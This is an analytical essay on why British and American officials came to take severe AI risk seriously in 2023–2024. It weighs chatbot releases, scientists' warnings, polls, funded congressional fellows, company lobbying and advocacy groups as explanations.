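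The country that hosted a meeting also influenced what governments said there. In December 2023, six weeks after Bletchley, members of the Global Partnership on AI agreed a declaration in New Delhi. *AI Safety* (2024) describes it as more favourable to innovation than the Bletchley declaration, and as implying that some compromises on safety might be necessary. Britain and the United States belonged to both groups and can hardly have changed their view of the danger in six weeks, so the difference more likely came from the hosts and the other members.

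Political institutions probably mattered too. Chatham House concludes from case studies of past crises that whether a crisis leads to effective governance depends on how people frame it, whether someone has concentrated and legitimate authority, whether channels for coordination exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. A British prime minister can call a summit and set up a new unit within months. An American president can issue an order, but a Senate majority leader has to persuade dozens of colleagues. By July 2023, Blumenthal was at least as alarmed as Sunak but had far less power to act.

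### Britain's response to a perceived crisis

The main academic study of the British change is Cheung's *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025). Her policy analysis focuses on how people describe a problem and which responses that description makes seem reasonable. She finds that the release of well-known models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread fears of an existential threat to humanity, and that Britain changed its approach in response to this perceived crisis.

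Cheung's account explains how public use of ChatGPT and scientists' warnings could have worked together. The chatbot made people feel that something had suddenly changed, and scientists told them what the change meant. Someone who had only used ChatGPT might have seen a threat to exams or office jobs. Once scientists had described the technology as a danger to humanity, a summit and a national testing body seemed proportionate.

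She also describes what she calls digital agenda-setting power, the ability to decide which questions about technology policymakers discuss. EUI's *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest* similarly asks who defines the agenda of frontier AI, and criticizes the fact that unforeseen capabilities and testing took up much of the attention at Bletchley.

The British case fits Cheung's argument well on timing, but less well on how much changed. Ministers kept the white paper's plan to rely on existing regulators and added a summit and an institute. A study of one country also cannot easily separate the influence of a frame from the influence of the events behind it. If GPT-4 had alarmed Sunak directly, he might have used the same language because it was available. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) treats extinction mainly as a source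 of attention-grabbing headlines and argues for more concern about what AI does to shared knowledge and public debate. This view does not undermine her evidence that the frame changed policy, since that evidence would hold whether or not the danger was real.

### What American voters thought

Pollsters asked Americans directly about extinction in 2023, but they seldom did the same with officials. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research group with an interest in existential risk, polled 2,444 American adults online and weighted the answers to match the population. It reworded several questions from polls by YouGov and Monmouth University. In July, YouGov questioned 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a new group that campaigns for strict regulation, which published the results in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*.

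| Poll in 2023 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | Should a federal agency regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines? | 55% in favour, 41% against |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Almost the same question | 70% yes, 21% no |
| YouGov, spring | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? (no time limit) | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | How likely is this within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely |
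| Rethink Priorities, April | How likely is this within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
| AIPI, July | Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 76% yes |

The share of Americans who feared extinction ranged from 9% to 76%, depending on the question. Most of the gap comes from the wording "could eventually", because a person can agree that something could eventually happen while thinking it very unlikely. AIPI also reported that 70% agreed with the extinction statement, and that 72% wanted to slow AI development while 8% wanted to speed it up. In the same press release, AIPI gave two different figures, 83% and 86%, for the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

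Poll wording even affected whether more people expected AI to do good or harm overall. In January, Monmouth found that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected the reverse. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines, and it offered fewer answer choices.

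These polls are poor evidence that voters pushed politicians to focus on severe risks. Only 4% of Americans in the April poll picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. AIPI conceded that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues. Support for regulation also predated ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. In a Harris poll that month for the research organisation MITRE, 82% said they supported government regulation of AI.

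Support for a regulator modelled on the medicines agency seems to have grown by 15 points between January and April, close to the rise among local American officials over the year to mid-2023. The two pollsters used different samples and methods, so some of the increase may not be real. If it is real, officials and voters were probably reacting to the same products and news, and neither group was necessarily following the other.

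Older data give some support to the idea that Congress follows the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter between 2017 and 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress. Increases in public messages about AI in general or its economic benefits helped to predict later increases in Congress's messages, beyond what Congress's own past activity would predict. Increases in public messages about AI's ethical and social dangers did not. This suggests that voters can get Congress to notice AI without getting it to share their concerns. Schiff warns that his method gives only limited support for a causal claim, and his data end three years before ChatGPT.

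Blumenthal gave his constituents' fears as one reason for his change of view in July 2023, but his account of uncontrolled AI came from experts.

### The funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related subject. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

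Critics quoted by Politico feared that this network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately. Many also saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Lazzaro described the influence as covert, though she noted that a 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such placements.

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find posts lasting one or two years. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reports that Horizon's stated purpose is to close the gap between policymakers and new technology, and that most of its fellows specialise in AI or biotechnology. Horizon was meeting a real need, because congressional staff had complained for years that they lacked good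 technical advice, but it could still influence policy through the people it chose to train.

Horizon received $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to start up, and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another organisation of Moskovitz and his wife, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. For comparison, Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2022. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also funding some of the congressional aides who worked on AI.

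All of this is evidence of access, as is the claim by a supporter, in Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Evidence that fellows changed minds would have to include an official's views before and after the fellow arrived, and a comparison with officials who had no fellow.

The Senate roadmap of May 2024 is rough evidence that funded fellows did not strongly influence what senators concluded about severe risk. Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young wrote it, and at least the last three had had a funded fellow, yet the four senators barely mentioned existential risk. Fellows may have had more influence on the agenda, because the same senators had held a forum on "alignment" and "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023, and someone in their offices evidently knew those terms.

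Blumenthal is the critics' strongest example. In May 2023 he took Altman's warning to be about jobs, in July he spoke of human extinction, and by October he had a fellow. But Lazzaro does not say when the fellow arrived, and Blumenthal gave other reasons for the change. Josh Hawley, who was not on Politico's list, supported the same licensing proposal for his own reasons.

Politico also reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, had played key roles in Biden's executive order. Helping with the text of an order is closer to influencing policy than working in a Senate office is. But it is still unclear whether RAND persuaded officials that the danger was serious or whether officials who already thought so asked RAND for help.

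### Sunak's advisers

A month before its story on the fellows, Politico published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", which linked the British government's turn towards safety to people associated with effective altruism. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made the same charge much more rudely, claiming that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with Silicon Valley billionaires' money.

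Ian Hogarth is the adviser whose views are easiest to date. In the spring of 2023 he published an essay on the dangers of "God-like AI", writing that "we are not powerless to slow down this race", as Ritchie and colleagues quote him. Ministers knew his views when they appointed him to run their taskforce in June, after No 10 had already mentioned existential threats. His appointment therefore shows that Sunak's government wanted to hear such warnings by June, but it does not explain what had first persuaded the government. Hogarth clearly mattered a great deal to government capacity, because he recruited the people who tested the models.

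### Company heads and the charge of capture

Critics who accuse AI companies of capturing governments mean different things. Yann LeCun thought that company heads spread fear to get regulation that would shut out competitors. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, by the New York research group AI Now Institute, argues almost the reverse, that concern about existential risk often drew attention away from making laws and enforcing existing ones. It also says that governments let the industry lead the safety work that followed, most of which was voluntary.

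California's frontier model bill, SB 1047, tested these claims in 2024 because it dealt with catastrophic risk and applied only to the largest developers. Large parts of the industry fought it, whereas LeCun's claim implied that the largest developers would welcome it. Altman had told senators that regulation was essential, but the AI Now Institute notes that fifteen months later he was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. Eight Democratic members of Congress told the governor that they feared for California's innovation economy, and he vetoed the bill.

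The fight over the bill fits AI Now's account better than LeCun's. It also fits a third possibility, that some company heads were sincerely worried but disliked this bill, or any bill that would cost them money. The companies' motives matter less for officials' understanding than whether officials heard from anyone else. Sunak's government had Bengio among its reviewers and warned in an annex that companies had a commercial interest in predicting that AGI would arrive soon.

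There is fairly strong evidence that companies shaped governments' remedies. The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and Britain's early access to models were all voluntary, and Britain dropped its request for model weights when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic refused to hand them over. There is weaker evidence that companies created officials' concern. Altman and Amodei met Harris's officials and Sunak's within three weeks, but only the British statement mentioned existential threats.

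Demis Hassabis had access to two British governments that behaved very differently, so access to the same expert did not reliably produce fear of extinction. He briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). In November 2024 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, brought him to a cabinet meeting under Keir Starmer, whose ministers were struggling with tight budgets. Hassabis presented AI as a solution to their problems, and the cabinet agreed to commit to the technology. Starmer's government later delayed its AI bill. Hassabis may have influenced both prime ministers, or they may each have asked him for what they needed.

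### David Sacks's version of the complaint

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, made the charge about the whole American public, not just officials. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried.

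The Future of Life Institute alone received over $600 million, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the case for existential risk. Sacks's evidence that such funding changed public opinion was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could help explain the gap. A Monmouth poll had already found Americans gloomy about AI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter.

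Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised, and that much of its work promoted scientific progress. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map were more fragmented than Sacks supposed. He added that most people fear immediate harms from AI, such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, rather than the harms the billionaires talk about. The April 2023 poll supports this claim, since so few people named AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

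Adelstein also said that a belief does not become false because rich people share it. Officials' acceptance of a risk likewise does not show that the case for it is sound. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that such unprecedented concern among governments needs an equally strong argument to support it, and that recent versions of the argument about AI seeking power fall short. If that is right, officials were persuaded more by who was speaking and what they had seen a chatbot do than by the reasoning.

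### Was there a "risk awareness moment"?

In spring 2023 Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities proposed the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. By extreme measures he meant those that most people would previously have thought unthinkable, such as a pause in development, or that are very burdensome, such as monitoring exactly how the largest computing clusters are used. An accident, a film, a speech or a steady run of impressive results could bring about such a moment. Guest allowed that concern might grow gradually or in several jumps, and he expected different groups to reach the point at different times, if at all.

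He also explained why awareness might not lead to action. Governments might be unable to act in time, might judge the benefits worth the danger, or might fail to reach an agreement because each feared the others would cheat. Concern about one risk also need not help with another. To show that the American government was already willing to take extreme measures, he cited its restriction of chip exports to China, which predated ChatGPT and was aimed at the Chinese military.

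The idea is hard to test, because nobody can see that a measure has become possible until a government adopts it or comes close. Governments' actions in 2023 and 2024 do not show such a change. The Bletchley governments did not propose a pause, Congress did not pass a licensing law, and the duties that Biden and the EU imposed let companies continue building more powerful models. But licensing did become something that senators of both parties could support in public.

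Guest allows for uneven change, which describes the period better than the single moment the name implies. Awareness rose quickly in No 10 and in Blumenthal's office, while Swedish politicians wrote nothing in the newspapers about long-term risk and most members of Congress said little about AI. The closest Congress came to an extreme measure was a bill to ban superintelligence, which appeared only in September 2026, after AI agents had caused real incidents.

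### How well each explanation is supported

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is the best-supported cause of governments' new attention to AI. It explains why so many took up the subject within months of each other after years of neglect, and Arati Prabhakar's demonstration to Biden is a documented example. It explains little about why some of them began to speak of extinction. Officials who knew only the chatbot tended to worry about visible problems such as false information and privacy, or to conclude later that it was useful for everyday tasks such as recipes.

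Scientists' warnings come next, and are the best-supported explanation for what leaders said about severe risk. Sunak and von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud, Guterres cited the warnings of AI's creators, and Blumenthal named expert testimony as a reason for his change of view. Probably neither the warnings nor public use of AI would have been enough alone. Warnings from 2014 to 2022, before there was a striking product, had not produced a similar change among officials, and Italy's regulator first responded to ChatGPT over data protection rather than severe risk.

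Company access ranks third among the explanations. Sunak cited the developers' own worries as a reason to take the danger seriously. Those worries made the scientists' warnings more believable, because companies do not usually warn that their own products might cause human extinction. The developers' cooperation also determined what governments could test, and company access helped to keep the response voluntary.

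National ambition and rivalry explain the form of governments' response better than they explain the concern behind it, since they worked against concern about severe risk as often as they supported it. Ritchie and colleagues present the summit as part of Britain's search for a global role, and quote Sunak's hope of making the country "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The same motive led France to protect Mistral, and led officials in Washington to favour work on cyberattacks and weapons over work on loss of control.

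The effect of advocacy is harder to separate from that of the scientists' warnings, because its best-documented success was organising the scientists. The Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded, published the statement that leaders later read out. Without those groups, Hinton and Bengio would still have spoken, but they probably would not have signed a one-sentence statement with the heads of three AI companies. There is good evidence that advocates also gained access to officials separately, through funded fellows and advisers, but very little that this changed officials' minds.

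Public opinion is the explanation with the least support. Voters were uneasy about AI and wanted regulation, so politicians could safely raise the subject, but few voters were thinking about extinction and hardly any were demanding that their leaders think about it.
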